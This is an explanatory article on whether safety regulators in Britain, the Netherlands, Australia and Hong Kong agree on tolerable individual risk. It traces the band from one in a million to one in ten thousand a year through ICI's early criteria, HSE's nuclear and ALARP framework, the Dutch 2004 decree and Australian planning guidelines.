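# Do safety regulators agree on a tolerable level of individual risk? The band from one in a million to one in ten thousand a year

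## What is the claimed common band of individual risk?

Individual risk is the yearly probability that a given hazard kills one particular person, who may be real or hypothetical. Safety regulators use it to judge chemical plants, gas stores and other major hazards, where one accident could kill people outside the site. Regulators in Britain, the Netherlands, Australia, Hong Kong and elsewhere have set figures for how much of this risk the public should bear, and people who work with those figures often say that the regulators agree. On the usual account, a yearly risk of about one in a million is broadly acceptable for a member of the public, and anything above about one in ten thousand is intolerable. The range between those two figures is the claimed common band.

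### What the figures measure

Analysts arrive at an individual risk by adding up accidents. They list the ways in which a plant can fail, estimate how often each failure happens, and model what it would release, where the wind would carry the release and how likely a person at a given spot would be to die. For that spot,

individual risk = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

where f is the yearly frequency of an accident and p is the probability that this accident kills the person there. Suppose a tank ruptures once in 100,000 years, the wind blows towards a certain house one time in ten, and the gas kills half the people it reaches. The rupture then adds one in two million a year to the risk at the house, and every other accident on the list adds its own share. The name for the whole exercise is quantitative risk assessment.

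Regulators usually calculate individual risk for a hypothetical person. In the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* (2009), a comparison of European rules, the consultant Nijs Jan Duijm explains that the Dutch and the Flemish assume someone who stays in one spot all the time without protection. The result, called location-based risk, describes a place whether or not anybody lives there. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, also uses a hypothetical person, but the method in HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) allows for the chance that this person is indoors when the accident happens.

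Individual risk does not measure how many people die in the same accident. If each of a town's 100,000 people has a one in a million chance a year of being killed by the same plant, the plant kills one of them every ten years on average. The individual risk is the same whether those deaths happen one at a time in small accidents or in a catastrophe that kills 1,000 people once in 10,000 years. Regulators therefore measure the risk of accidents with many deaths separately, as societal risk. They usually plot it as an F-N curve, which shows the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people, and compare the curve with a criterion line. A New South Wales planning guideline, *HIPAP 4* (2023), explains that there are two measures because people's concern for their own lives hardly depends on whether the danger is an isolated accident or a disaster, whereas society reacts mostly to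 disasters. Milloy, in an introduction to risk acceptance criteria, found that practitioners agree less about societal risk than about individual risk, and the common band covers only individual risk.

At one in ten thousand a year, the same plant would kill ten people in the town every year. In a real town, risk falls with distance from the plant, and only the nearest households come close to the maximum. The Open University's *Communicating risk* likens one in a million to 30 seconds in a year, and by the same measure one in ten thousand is about 53 minutes. The table below adds some everyday British risks, which HSE rounded to the nearest power of ten when it revised its nuclear document in 1992.

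| Yearly risk to each person | Deaths expected in a town of 100,000 | Same risk over 70 years | Comparable British risk around 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 a year | about 1 in 140 | death in a traffic accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 a year | about 1 in 1,400 | fatal accident at work in the very safest industries |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 every 10 years | about 1 in 14,000 | gas fire or explosion at home |
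| 1 in 10 million | 1 every 100 years | about 1 in 140,000 | lightning |

On HSE's figures, a British man of 20 then had roughly a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying within the year from any cause. An extra risk at the top of the band, one in ten thousand, would have raised that chance by about 11 per cent, and one at the bottom, one in a million, by about a tenth of one per cent.

Every figure in the band is a risk per year. American agencies often state cancer risk per lifetime, which is by convention 70 years, so a lifetime risk of one in a million is about one in 70 million a year. Collections of thresholds put figures for different periods side by side. For example, *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a post on the LessWrong forum, lists American lifetime figures for air pollutants alongside probabilities of dangerous failure per hour.

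### The three British regions

The band's terms come from a British scheme that divides risk into three regions. HSE developed the scheme for nuclear power, then extended it to every risk from work in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

HSE calls a risk intolerable, or "unacceptable", if it is above one in ten thousand a year for a member of the public or one in a thousand a year for a worker. It would rule out the activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. Below one in a million a year, for workers and public alike, the risk is broadly acceptable. HSE does not usually ask for further precautions at that level, but operators still have a legal duty to take any that are reasonably practicable.

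Between the two boundaries, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The operator must keep spending on safety until further expense would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In the nuclear document, HSE distinguished tolerating a risk from accepting it, which means taking it "pretty well as it is". People who tolerate a risk live with it for the sake of some benefit, trusting that somebody is controlling it and will reduce it further when possible.

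For chemical sites, the risk region determines how much an operator has to prove. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (the Control of Major Accident Hazards regulations), an operator in the intolerable region must act almost regardless of cost. An operator in the middle region must argue the case for its own site, in more depth as the risk rises, while one in the broadly acceptable region can point to up-to-date codes and established good practice. The numbers therefore mostly affect how hard an inspector presses the operator, and they determine whether the plant may run only in the intolerable region.

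Some regimes distinguish a limit value, which an operator must meet by law, from a target value, which it should meet but may exceed for stated reasons. HSE called its own figures "merely guidelines" in 2001, for readers to interpret with common sense, although its upper boundary sounds like a limit value. It added that the upper limits "rarely bite" because most British industries do much better and because public concern about an accident often decides first whether a risk is tolerable. The framework remains current. When HSE (2025) announced that it was republishing the framework as web pages, it said it did not intend to change the principles.

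### Who says that regulators agree

The clearest statement of agreement comes from a Danish Environmental Protection Agency report. Danish authorities wanted to know what other European countries required around major hazard sites, so Duijm, of the Technical University of Denmark, collected the rules of seven places. He concluded that European practice has "converged towards consensus" on the order of magnitude of individual or location-based risk. Under that consensus, the yearly risk of death for the general population must be less than one in a million.

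That is a strong claim, but it has some weaknesses. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency published the report, but according to the preface, its conclusions are not necessarily those of the authorities that commissioned the work. Duijm claims consensus on an order of magnitude, which leaves room for national figures a few times higher or lower. In discussing the country rules, he finds "agreement among the selected EU countries" on one in a million shortly after noting "significant differences" in their acceptance criteria and methods of analysis. Both findings can be true, since countries can share a number but apply different rules around it. His statement of consensus also does not mention one in ten thousand, so it supports only the lower edge of the band.

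TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a Dutch engineering textbook, says that limit values in various fields range from one in a million to one in ten thousand a year. This range has the same edges as the common band, but it describes how limits differ between fields. A limit value, the textbook explains, sets a minimum level of safety for everybody, so one field forbids any risk above one in ten thousand while another forbids any above one in a million. HSE's scheme, by contrast, uses both numbers in a single regime and allows risks between them on conditions.

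In 2001, HSE wrote that its upper limits of one in a thousand a year for workers and one in ten thousand a year for the public "reflect agreements reached at international level". It did not name the agreements in that passage.

These statements agree less than they first seem to. One in a million a year is the upper limit in the consensus as Duijm words it, but in HSE's general scheme it is the level at which the regulator stops pressing for further reductions. If a chemical plant exposes a family living next door to a risk of one in 100,000 a year, that risk is ten times too high by Duijm's wording. Under HSE's scheme it is in the middle of the tolerable region, and the plant may carry on once further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

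### Same figures, equal protection, separate judgements

"Regulators agree on a tolerable level of risk" can mean that their figures are the same, that people get the same protection under those figures, or that each regulator arrived at its figures independently. People who cite the band tend to assert all three, though the evidence can be good for one and poor for another.

Reading the regulators' rules is mostly enough to tell whether their figures are the same. It also matters whether each figure is an upper or lower limit, whether it is legally binding, and whether it applies to existing plants as well as new ones.

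Equal protection is harder to establish, because the meaning of a risk figure depends on who is at risk and of what. A person who never leaves the spot has a higher calculated risk than one who goes out to work, so a limit of one in a million is stricter if it applies to the first person. The harm may also be something other than death. When HSE advises on new buildings near chemical plants, it calculates the chance that a hypothetical person receives a "dangerous dose", an exposure that badly hurts most people and kills some of them. HSE's nuclear document also applied its upper limit to each large plant separately, so a household near two plants could in principle bear twice the limit. Finally, different teams of analysts can produce results that differ by a factor of 100, the full width of the band. Duijm notes in the Danish Environmental Protection Agency report that this is not uncommon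 when they use different data.

HSE did not expect all countries to draw the line in the same place. It wrote in 2001 that "what is unacceptable in one society may be tolerable in another". If many societies nevertheless settled on the same two numbers, that needs explaining. Regulators may have reached them independently, because something common to all societies, such as ordinary death rates or the way people treat small dangers, leads every careful regulator to the same answer. Or one regulator may have published first and the others followed.

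An organisation that needs risk criteria can easily copy them. DNV's *Risk criteria*, written by a firm that advises industry on safety, mentions choosing from the criteria others use as "a simple solution", although it also describes working them out from first principles. Burnup and Smith, two British risk consultants, report that industry widely uses HSE's 2001 document to set the boundaries between the regions. HSE states that some industry bodies draw on its framework, which it never meant as guidance for the companies it regulates. This evidence shows how many apparently separate endorsements can rest on a single document, but it concerns companies and trade bodies, so it doesn't show that any foreign regulator copied HSE.

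For somebody who only wants to know what the law requires in Rotterdam or Sydney, the origin of the number is a curiosity. It matters a great deal to anyone who wants to carry the band over to a new hazard, because the argument for doing so usually leans on the agreement: so many regulators can hardly all be wrong. How much weight that argument bears depends on whether they judged separately. Suppose a regulator working alone settles on the most defensible order of magnitude six times in ten, and on each of four worse ones one time in ten. A single regulator's choice then favours its figure over any rival by 6 to 1. Three regulators who reach the same figure separately favour it by 6 × 6 × 6, or 216 to 1. If two of the three copied the first, the odds stay at 6 to 1, however long the list of countries grows. (The percentages are invented, and real cases are messier. A regulator that tests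 a foreign figure against local deaths and local opinion before adopting it adds something, though less than one that started from nothing.)

A copied figure may still be a sensible convention, and it spares companies from facing a different standard in every country. But its authority then depends on the reasons of whoever set it first, and those reasons concerned particular risks. HSE wrote that it derived its upper limits for the activities that are hardest to control. Its lower figure is a judgement about which risks people in Britain ignore in daily life, provided that they get some benefit and that proper precautions are in place. Some writers on AI have already applied the band to a hazard that HSE did not have in mind. Even within British industry, HSE warned in 1992 that using its approach beyond nuclear power did not mean applying precisely the same limits to every risk.

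## Where did the British figures come from?

British chemical engineers were setting acceptable death rates for their own plants more than ten years before HSE published limits for the public. In the 1960s, the chemical company ICI's plants grew large and complicated. After one or two dangerous incidents, the company concluded that it could no longer rely on learning from accidents, because a single failure might now do too much damage. Its engineers began to examine each new project for hazards before construction. Once they could estimate how often a plant would kill someone, they had to decide what rate was acceptable.

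### Death rates at ICI

ICI counted deaths per 100 million hours of exposure, which is the total worked by 1,000 people who each work 2,500 hours a year for 40 years. A rate of 2 means that a hazard would kill two of those 1,000 people during their working lives.

In *The Quantitative Measurement of Process Safety*, written at ICI in the mid-1970s, Gibson explains how the company chose its figures. In 1971 T. A. Kletz had put the chemical industry's fatal accident rate at about 3.5 and proposed that no single hazard should expose an employee to more than about a tenth of that. This limit became 0.4. Gibson's division noticed that chemicals and processes caused only about half of the deaths, while falls and moving objects caused the rest. It settled on a rate of 2 for all process hazards together, a figure it "reached subjectively". In *The Development and Application of Quantitative Risk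 Criteria for Chemical Processes*, Bulloch (1974) describes another ICI rule, that no employee on a new project should run a greater risk than the company's average in its ten safest consecutive years on record.

Under these rules, a chemical company was judged against its own safety record, which was good by industrial standards. Industrial accidents had killed too few members of the public to provide a similar record for the neighbours. Gibson argued that the neighbours' risk should be considerably lower than the employees', because employees had training and protective clothing and had chosen the job. Using a list of everyday causes of death, he suggested that a rate between 0.001 and 0.02 "ought to cause little public concern", a range from lightning to accidental aspirin poisoning. He then asked his audience how the industry should choose a figure.

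The table converts these rates into yearly risks, assuming 2,500 hours a year for employees and constant exposure for the public.

| Deaths per 100 million hours | What the rate described | Yearly risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | Chemical industry employees, about 1971 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 2 | ICI criterion for all process hazards, employees | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.4 | ICI criterion for any one hazard, employees | 1 in 100,000 |
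| 0.02 | Top of Gibson's range for the public | 1 in 570,000 |
| 0.001 | Bottom of Gibson's range for the public | 1 in 11 million |

Gibson's range for the public includes one in a million, but he doesn't single out that figure in his paper. His criterion for employees is 20 times stricter than the limit of one in a thousand that HSE later adopted for workers. This is partly because his criterion leaves out falls and other ordinary accidents, and partly because ICI wanted a level that a good company should reach, while HSE wanted a maximum for all companies.

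Gibson allowed some risks above his level. If ICI could not reach the level at reasonable cost, he wanted it to compare the price of further precautions with the losses they would prevent, valuing a life at between £100,000 and £1 million. The company could then accept the remaining risk until better technology became available. He meant this to put numbers on the legal phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable". His scheme had a lower threshold and an economic test above it, much like HSE's, but it had no upper limit beyond which cost could no longer justify a risk.

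### How HSE came to publish limits

HSE published its limits because Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public planning inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that it publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public should tolerate from nuclear power. He thought that public opinion should underlie such decisions, but that the public knew too little to form one. HSE recalled that this attitude was new. Many experts had believed that the figures were too uncertain and difficult for most people, and some had said that discussing them in public would only stir up objections to things that did not really bother anybody.

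HSE published the first version of its nuclear document in February 1988 and the public's comments on it that November. Another inquiry, led by Michael Barnes, then examined the document while considering plans for a new power station at Hinkley Point. HSE took account of the comments and both inquiries when it revised the text in 1992.

A study group of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, reported on risk assessment in 1983. A government advisory committee on major hazards quoted the group, and HSE drew on the committee's thinking for its advice about new building near chemical sites. But where HSE justifies its general limits, it argues from British accident statistics and cites neither the study group nor ICI.

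### One in a thousand, then one in ten thousand

HSE started from the risks that workers faced. Around 1990, the highest risk of death that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted was about one in a thousand a year. Miners at the coal face, roofworkers, offshore oil workers and others in the riskier jobs of risky industries faced this level of risk. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers, faced a higher risk. HSE concluded that one in a thousand a year was a reasonable dividing line between what a substantial group of workers could just tolerate for much of a working life and what was unacceptable for all but exceptional groups. It admitted that gaps in the statistics made the risks of these jobs hard to estimate.

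A limit drawn from the worst common practice will forbid very little of what already happens. It also depends on a generous reading of "accepted", since a roofworker may not know the figure or may have no other job to go to. HSE claimed only that workers know of their risks and "have some choices in the matter".

HSE derived the limit for the public from the limit for workers. If workers could tolerate a risk of one in a thousand a year, the most that anybody should tolerate from a single large plant "could not be less than ten times lower". HSE said the public's limit should be lower because members of the public cannot choose whether to run the risk, and some are especially susceptible to harm. These are good reasons for protecting neighbours better than employees, but they don't explain why the factor should be ten rather than five or fifty.

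The factor of ten between the limits for workers and the public probably came from radiation protection. British law already limited workers to 50 millisieverts of radiation a year and members of the public to 5. HSE first gave its reasons for protecting the public more strictly when it explained those dose limits, and it referred back to them when it set the limits on risk. It did not say outright that it had borrowed the ratio.

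The unnamed international agreements that HSE credited in 2001 may also have been about radiation. By HSE's estimate, each millisievert adds about 5 in 100,000 to a person's chance of dying from cancer. The International Commission on Radiological Protection had recently recommended that workers receive no more than 20 millisieverts a year on average, which comes to one in a thousand for each year of work, the same as HSE's limit for workers. But the match may be partly coincidence, because HSE's limit for the public was already its "existing position" when it incorporated the new radiation figures.

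HSE remarked that one in ten thousand would "as it happens" equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. HSE made this comparison after reaching the figure, though people who cite the band sometimes offer it as the justification. The comparison would be a weak justification anyway, because drivers take the risk to get somewhere and have some control over it. In the same document HSE observed that people want the risks others impose on them to be very low compared with the risks they choose.

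Barnes had wanted stricter limits at Hinkley Point of one in 100,000 for any member of the public and an average of one in 5,000 for the workers on a plant. HSE rejected the worker average as a standard because it would change if the operator counted temporary staff or people who never work with radiation. HSE decided that the limit for the public was a condition for approving one power station. It kept one in ten thousand as the maximum for any large plant in any industry, but adopted one in 100,000 as a benchmark for new nuclear stations because designers could broadly achieve it and inspectors could measure it. HSE expected most people near such a station to face a risk of about one in a million and a handful to face slightly more than the benchmark.

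From 1992 Britain had two upper figures for the public, one ten times stricter than the other. The looser figure came from comparisons with other dangers, and the stricter one reflected what engineers could achieve by then.

### Why one in a million

HSE was tentative about the lower boundary. In 1992 it wrote that the level of risk below which nobody need pay for further improvements "might be taken to be" one in a million a year. This was roughly equal to the risk of being electrocuted at home and a hundredth of the risk of dying in traffic. HSE conceded that a risk of this size was "not altogether negligible".

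By 2001 HSE was firmer and gave more reasons. It wrote that a person's chance of dying from any cause, averaged over a lifetime, is about one in a hundred a year, so an extra risk of one in a million a year raises that chance by 0.01%. People put up with risks at least that large when they use gas and electricity or travel by air. HSE added that such activities often prevent more deaths than they cause. Electricity, for example, kills some people every year, but it also heats homes and powers life-support machines.

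The comparison with everyday risks shows that one in a million is small, but it would show much the same for one in 300,000 or one in three million. HSE seems to have chosen the nearest power of ten. The point about electricity supports a different idea, that a dangerous activity can be worth having. By that reasoning, large enough benefits would justify a risk well above one in a million, so a regulator can't use it to choose a threshold.

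HSE can act on a risk even when the average is below the one-in-a-million boundary, as its own example of gas in the home shows. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million each year in Great Britain. HSE still took enforcement action, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, who were often young, at greater risk than everyone else. HSE wrote that public concern about those cases in effect overrode the average.

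### How firmly HSE meant the figures

The calculated risks that an inspector compares with the limits are rough. HSE called its nuclear estimates "unavoidably broad" and warned readers not to take a chance of one in a million literally. The figure meant an event was about a hundred times less likely than the kind of chance people can judge from experience, such as dying in a car accident this year. In the first edition, HSE calculated the chance of an uncontrolled release from a reactor at about one in a million a year. After allowing for things that nobody could then quantify, it put the true figure between that and one in 100,000.

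In 1992 HSE warned that the nuclear limits did not apply precisely to every risk, because people accept some hazards more readily than others. This is hard to reconcile with the maximum of one in ten thousand that HSE proposed in the same document for "any large industrial plant in any industry". The two are consistent if the maximum applies to every industry and some hazards need stricter limits, as new nuclear stations did.

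In 2001 HSE also regarded one in a million as widely applicable, but said it had no equally general figure for the upper boundary, because an activity can be unacceptable for its effect on society even when it puts nobody at high individual risk. It applied one in ten thousand only to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". Quotations of the band usually leave out this difference between the two boundaries.

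Death rates from the time support HSE's remark that the upper limits are rarely a constraint. In 1999/2000 the yearly rate was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) combined, 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 389,000 in services. These are industry-wide averages, so they don't show the risk to roofworkers and others on whom HSE had based its worker limit. Still, they help explain why HSE found that none of the more than 150 responses to the draft identified an area where the criteria would cause difficulty.

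### Stricter figures for new buildings

HSE uses another set of figures when it advises local councils on proposals to build near chemical sites. It published them in 1989, drawing on the nuclear document and on ten years of its own work. They refer to the yearly chance that a person living at a given location will receive a dangerous dose, which is more likely than death.

| Yearly chance of a dangerous dose | How HSE treated a proposed development in 1992 |
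|---|---|
| Above 10 in a million | Substantial risk if the development would hold 25 people or more |
| Between 1 and 10 in a million | Depends on its size and other features |
| Below 1 in a million | Negligible risk for ordinary housing |
| Below 1 in 3 million (about 0.3 in a million) | The level HSE often looked for where many people would be vulnerable, as in a hospital |

HSE can be stricter about new housing because preventing a house from being built costs little compared with altering a working plant. Suppose a family already lives near a plant, where the yearly risk of death is one in 50,000. The plant may keep operating once its operator has taken every reasonably practicable precaution, but HSE would advise the council against a new housing estate next door.

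The planning figures also make some allowance for accidents that kill many people. A shopper spends so little time in a supermarket that the personal risk is tiny, but an accident during opening hours would be a disaster. HSE therefore treated a shop holding 100 people at its busiest, or a hotel holding 25, as equivalent to ten houses.

Anyone who takes these zones from the 2001 document may cite the wrong harm. HSE first describes its planning advice there in terms of a dangerous dose, but a paragraph later it gives the limits of 1 and 10 in a million as risks of death. The 1992 text states that the harm "is not the risk of death".

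### Targets for reactor accidents

Nuclear inspectors also had targets for how often a reactor might release radioactivity. As of 1992, designers had to reduce two kinds of accident to the following frequencies, so far as was reasonably practicable:

- An accident that could give the hypothetical person at greatest risk a dose of 1,000 millisieverts or more should happen no more than once in a million reactor years.
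- A "large release", which could still be far smaller than the one at Chernobyl, should happen no more than once in 10 million reactor years.

The targets apply to each reactor per year of operation, not to a whole site or to all the country's reactors together. A station with two reactors could meet them and still have accidents twice as often as a station with one.

To check a design, inspectors multiplied the chances along each chain of failures. In HSE's simplified example, the pumps that feed water to the boilers fail once in 100 years, and the automatic shutdown then fails one time in 100,000, so both fail together once in 10 million years. This met the inspectors' working rule, provided that nothing could disable both systems at once. The rule was that no single chain of faults should cause the first kind of accident more than once in 10 million years.

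These figures are accident frequencies, which do not convert directly into a person's chance of dying. On HSE's figures, a dose of 1,000 millisieverts carries roughly a 5 in 100 chance of fatal cancer. An accident that gave somebody that dose once in a million years would therefore add about one in 20 million a year to that person's risk. Other accidents would add to that risk, and HSE estimated the total from releases of every size at about one in a million a year for a plant that just met the inspectors' earlier principles.

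### Where the framework stands now

In July 2024 HSE's website still presented *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* as the account of how it makes decisions. By June 2025 HSE was directing readers to the National Archive for the document and reviewing the ALARP guidelines that its inspectors had used since 2001. HSE promised to keep the framework's principles but did not mention the figures, although nothing in the announcement suggests that it wants new ones.

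Change is more likely in nuclear power, which now has its own regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). In 2025 the prime minister asked an independent taskforce under John Fingleton to review nuclear regulation. In his covering letter to the final report, Fingleton (2025) put risk aversion first among the regulatory causes of high cost and delay. The summary of the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) calls on the government, instead of individual regulators, to define a national standard for the tolerability of risk. World Nuclear News reported in *Radical reforms needed to UK nuclear regulation, says taskforce* that clarifying tolerability and proportionality was meant to bring Britain "into line with the rest of the world".

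The taskforce also wants to change the test applied between the two boundaries. ONR's guidance still describes gross disproportion as the usual test of whether an operator has done enough. The taskforce would instead ask what is proportionate, taking several considerations into account, according to *A proportionate approach to health safety risk* by Burges Salmon, a law firm that proposed nearly identical wording. Operators could then stop spending on safety sooner, so people living near a reactor might face a higher risk even if the boundaries stayed at one in ten thousand and one in a million.

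The government has accepted all the recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*. It has already published *Ways of Working* (2025), which sets out principles for applying ALARP in the nuclear industry. ONR is consulting on new safety assessment principles in 2026. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* reports that an expert panel's findings on tolerability will directly inform them.

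There is some precedent for taking the decision away from the regulator. HSE wrote in 1992 that it was for Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks. But if the government now chooses different figures for reactors, the chemical industry will be left with limits that came from the nuclear industry, which will no longer use them.

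## What do the Dutch, Hong Kong and Australian rules say?

In the Netherlands, one in a million a year is a legal limit, whereas HSE called its own figures guidelines. The Dutch government set the limit in a 2004 decree on hazardous sites, *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen*, published in the official gazette, the Staatsblad. New South Wales and Western Australia also use one in a million for homes, but only to advise whoever decides on a plant. The figure usually quoted for Hong Kong is ten times higher, at one in 100,000 a year.

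### The Dutch limit

Dutch officials began using risk figures in the early 1980s, starting with liquefied petroleum gas (LPG). For some twenty years the figures were policy rather than law. Judges used them as a starting point when reviewing decisions, but it was doubtful whether they were binding. A minister promised a decree in 1993, but officials then spent years disagreeing about which level of government should set the limits and how strictly planners should have to follow them. Work on the decree sped up only after a fireworks depot exploded in Enschede in 2000.

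The decree limits location-based risk. In its explanatory notes, the government said it had dropped the term "individual risk" because it wrongly suggested that a real person was at the spot. Analysts count only deaths caused directly by the accident, which usually means those within two or three weeks, and leave out deaths from long-term effects.

The Dutch government sorted buildings into two groups, considering how many people are in a building, how long they stay, how frail they are and whether they could escape. Ordinary housing, schools, hospitals, large offices and hotels, and big shopping centres are "vulnerable", and for them one in a million a year is a limit value. Small offices, restaurants, most shops, swimming pools and playgrounds have "limited vulnerability", and for them the same number is only a target value. Scattered houses, at no more than two per hectare, are also in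 the second group, so an isolated farmhouse has only the target value.

The limit binds public authorities, not companies. Under the decree, an authority had to respect it when granting a permit for a new plant, counting both existing homes and those the zoning plan would allow. It also had to respect the limit when adopting a plan that would allow homes near a plant. Under earlier rules, an LPG filling station needed a safe distance from houses to get its permit, but councils did not have to keep new houses away from the station. For more than 90 per cent of the sites affected, officials looked up a distance in a table that the ministry had derived from the limit, so they did not have to calculate a risk.

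The decree gave existing plants time to comply. If a home or school faced a risk of more than one in 100,000 a year when the decree took effect, the authorities had three years to reduce the risk to that level. They generally had until 1 January 2010 to reduce it to one in a million. A permit to alter a plant in the meantime could not allow a risk above the current level or one in 100,000, whichever was lower. The minister could make exceptions for whole areas if an important interest required it and the risk could not be reduced further, but not where a home faced more than one in 100,000.

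The government set no deadline for existing small offices and other buildings of limited vulnerability, because it judged that bringing them all down to one in a million would cost society too much. They could stay where the risk was between one in 100,000 and one in a million. This may be why Basta, Neuvel and colleagues (2007), in *Risk-maps informing land-use planning processes*, give one in 100,000 as the threshold for such buildings, although the decree's target is one in a million.

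Cost therefore affected how well the Dutch protected people, but the government weighed it largely when it wrote the rule. HSE expects each operator to weigh it for each plant. Basta and colleagues describe the British approach as judgemental and the Dutch one as legally binding. They trace such differences to legal tradition, land scarcity and how each country organises its authorities. In Britain HSE advises on every site, whereas in the Netherlands provinces supervise the larger chemical plants and municipalities supervise the smaller ones.

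### Gaps in the limit, and the 2024 law

The Dutch limit applied to each site separately. A house near four plants that each added a risk of 0.8 in a million a year could face a total of 3.2 in a million without any breach of the decree. The government considered limiting the total but decided this would be too hard to administer, though authorities could take the total into account. According to the notes in the Staatsblad, combined risks did not in practice exceed the limits for existing situations. That is some reassurance, but the limit for those situations was then one in 100,000 a year.

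Another gap was that if a zoning plan was missing or out of date, or allowed houses where the risk was above the limit, the council could not refuse a building permit that met the other requirements. In 85 per cent of the municipalities researchers had examined, about half the plans were out of date. The government intended to close this gap by changing the housing law.

Accounts of Dutch policy before the decree usually mention a second figure, a "negligible" risk of one in 100 million a year. If they are right, the policy had two boundaries, as HSE's scheme does, but each was a hundred times lower. The decree contains no negligible level.

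The Environment and Planning Act replaced this system in January 2024. According to Omgevingsweb, a Dutch website on planning law, an authority must still consider the standards for location-based risk before it grants a permit, and the usual figure for homes is still one in a million. The authority must also consider whether an accident at one major hazard site could set off another next door, and it must look at "attention areas", which show how far a dangerous fire, explosion or toxic cloud could reach. These areas depend much more on what an accident would do than on how often one might happen. A notice in the municipal gazette, Gemeenteblad (2026), already lists separate attention areas for fires, explosions and toxic clouds, and a class of "very vulnerable" buildings that the 2004 decree did not have.

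### New South Wales

New South Wales first published its figures in 1990. The current version is in the Department of Planning's *Risk Criteria for Land Use Safety Planning* (2011), also known as HIPAP 4, which gives a different figure for each kind of land use.

| Land use | Yearly risk of death, in a million | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, schools, child care, housing for old people | 0.5 | 1 in 2 million |
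| Homes, hotels, tourist resorts | 1 | 1 in 1 million |
| Offices, shops, restaurants, entertainment centres | 5 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Sports grounds and active open space | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Industrial sites | 50 | 1 in 20,000 |

The department allows a higher figure for shops than for homes mainly because nobody is in a shop all the time. A shop assistant who works 40 hours a week where the risk is 5 in a million a year faces about 1.2 in a million a year at work, close to the figure for a home. The same calculation gives a worker on an industrial site about 12 in a million, so working hours do not explain the industrial figure. The department says only that people generally consider a higher risk acceptable in industrial areas.

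All these figures are advisory. The department calls one in a million "the limit for risk acceptability" in residential areas, but it tells planners to treat its criteria as targets, which makes the New South Wales figure for homes a target value in the Dutch decree's terms. A consent authority may approve a plant that exceeds the criteria if it has carefully considered the economic or social benefits, and the department warns against calling such a plant unsafe.

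The department would like existing plants to meet the same criteria as new ones but accepts that some cannot. Where the risk exceeds 10 in a million, it wants the operator to review the plant's safety and reduce the risk.

It is stricter about adding people. Above one in a million, planners should not allow more housing near a plant unless safeguards or other measures can bring the risk below that level. Above 10 in a million, they should not allow it even then.

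The department also sets criteria for injury, because a fire or gas cloud can hurt many people without killing them. Near homes, for example, heat strong enough to injure someone after 30 seconds should occur no more than 50 times in a million years.

### Western Australia

Western Australia started with two boundaries for residential areas. In 1987 its Environmental Protection Authority decided that a yearly risk of one in a million was "so small as to be acceptable" and that 10 in a million was too high. It would look further into anything in between.

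Western Australia's Environmental Protection Authority explains in *Criteria for the assessment of risk from industry* (1992) that in practice it made projects meet the lower figure. After more than four years it judged one in a million workable and left the upper figure out of its new criteria. The middle region disappeared because the authority had never made much use of it.

The new criteria resembled those of New South Wales. They allowed a risk of between 0.5 and 1 in a million a year for schools and hospitals, and 10 in a million for other non-industrial activities in the buffer zone around industry. Each plant had a target of 50 in a million at its own boundary.

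The authority used the criteria to advise the Minister for the Environment, who decided whether a project could go ahead and on what conditions. The criteria were for new plants. Where people already lived with a higher risk, the authority wanted a programme to reduce it or to change how the land was used. During the consultation, some people had asked the authority to hold existing industry to the same criteria, while others wanted to allow it ten times the risk.

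Western Australia was stricter than the Netherlands about clusters of plants. The authority applied its criterion for homes to the combined risk from existing industry and the proposed plant. The house near four plants, with a combined risk of 3.2 in a million, would have failed in Western Australia, although Dutch law would have passed it.

### Hong Kong and Victoria

Writers on risk criteria usually quote Hong Kong's planning guidelines as allowing no more than one in 100,000 a year outside a hazardous site. They usually report that in the Australian state of Victoria, the risk at the boundary of a new plant should not exceed one in 100,000 a year, and a risk below one in 10 million is acceptable. Between those two levels, the operator should take all practicable precautions.

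These figures are weaker evidence than the Dutch decree or the other two states' guidelines because they are second-hand, and people often quote figures without their conditions, as has happened with HSE's. If the second-hand figures are right, Hong Kong's maximum is ten times the Dutch limit for homes.

The table sets all of these beside the British figures, including the dangerous-dose figures that HSE uses when it advises on new building.

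| Regime | Yearly risk for people at home | What the figure is for | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, HSE's general scheme | 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million | Edge of the intolerable; level below which HSE does not usually press for more | Guidelines, alongside a legal duty to reduce risk |
| Britain, new building near chemical sites | 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 million (dangerous dose) | Advice for or against, depending on how many people would live there | Advice to councils |
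| Netherlands, 2004 decree | 1 in 1 million (1 in 100,000 for existing sites in the interim) | Limit for most homes, target for scattered ones | Binding on authorities |
| New South Wales | 1 in 1 million | Target | Advice to planning authorities |
| Western Australia, 1992 | 1 in 1 million | Acceptable level | Basis for advice to the minister |
| Hong Kong, as usually quoted | 1 in 100,000 | Maximum outside the site | Planning guideline |
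| Victoria, as usually quoted | 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million | Maximum at a new plant's boundary; acceptable level | Guidance |

### One in ten thousand outside Britain

None of the other regimes uses one in ten thousand as its upper boundary for people at home. The New South Wales guideline describes HSE's limit of one in ten thousand, but adopts the ALARP principle "without necessarily endorsing the HSE criteria". It also states that some risks are unacceptable whatever the advantages, but doesn't give the level of individual risk at which this applies.

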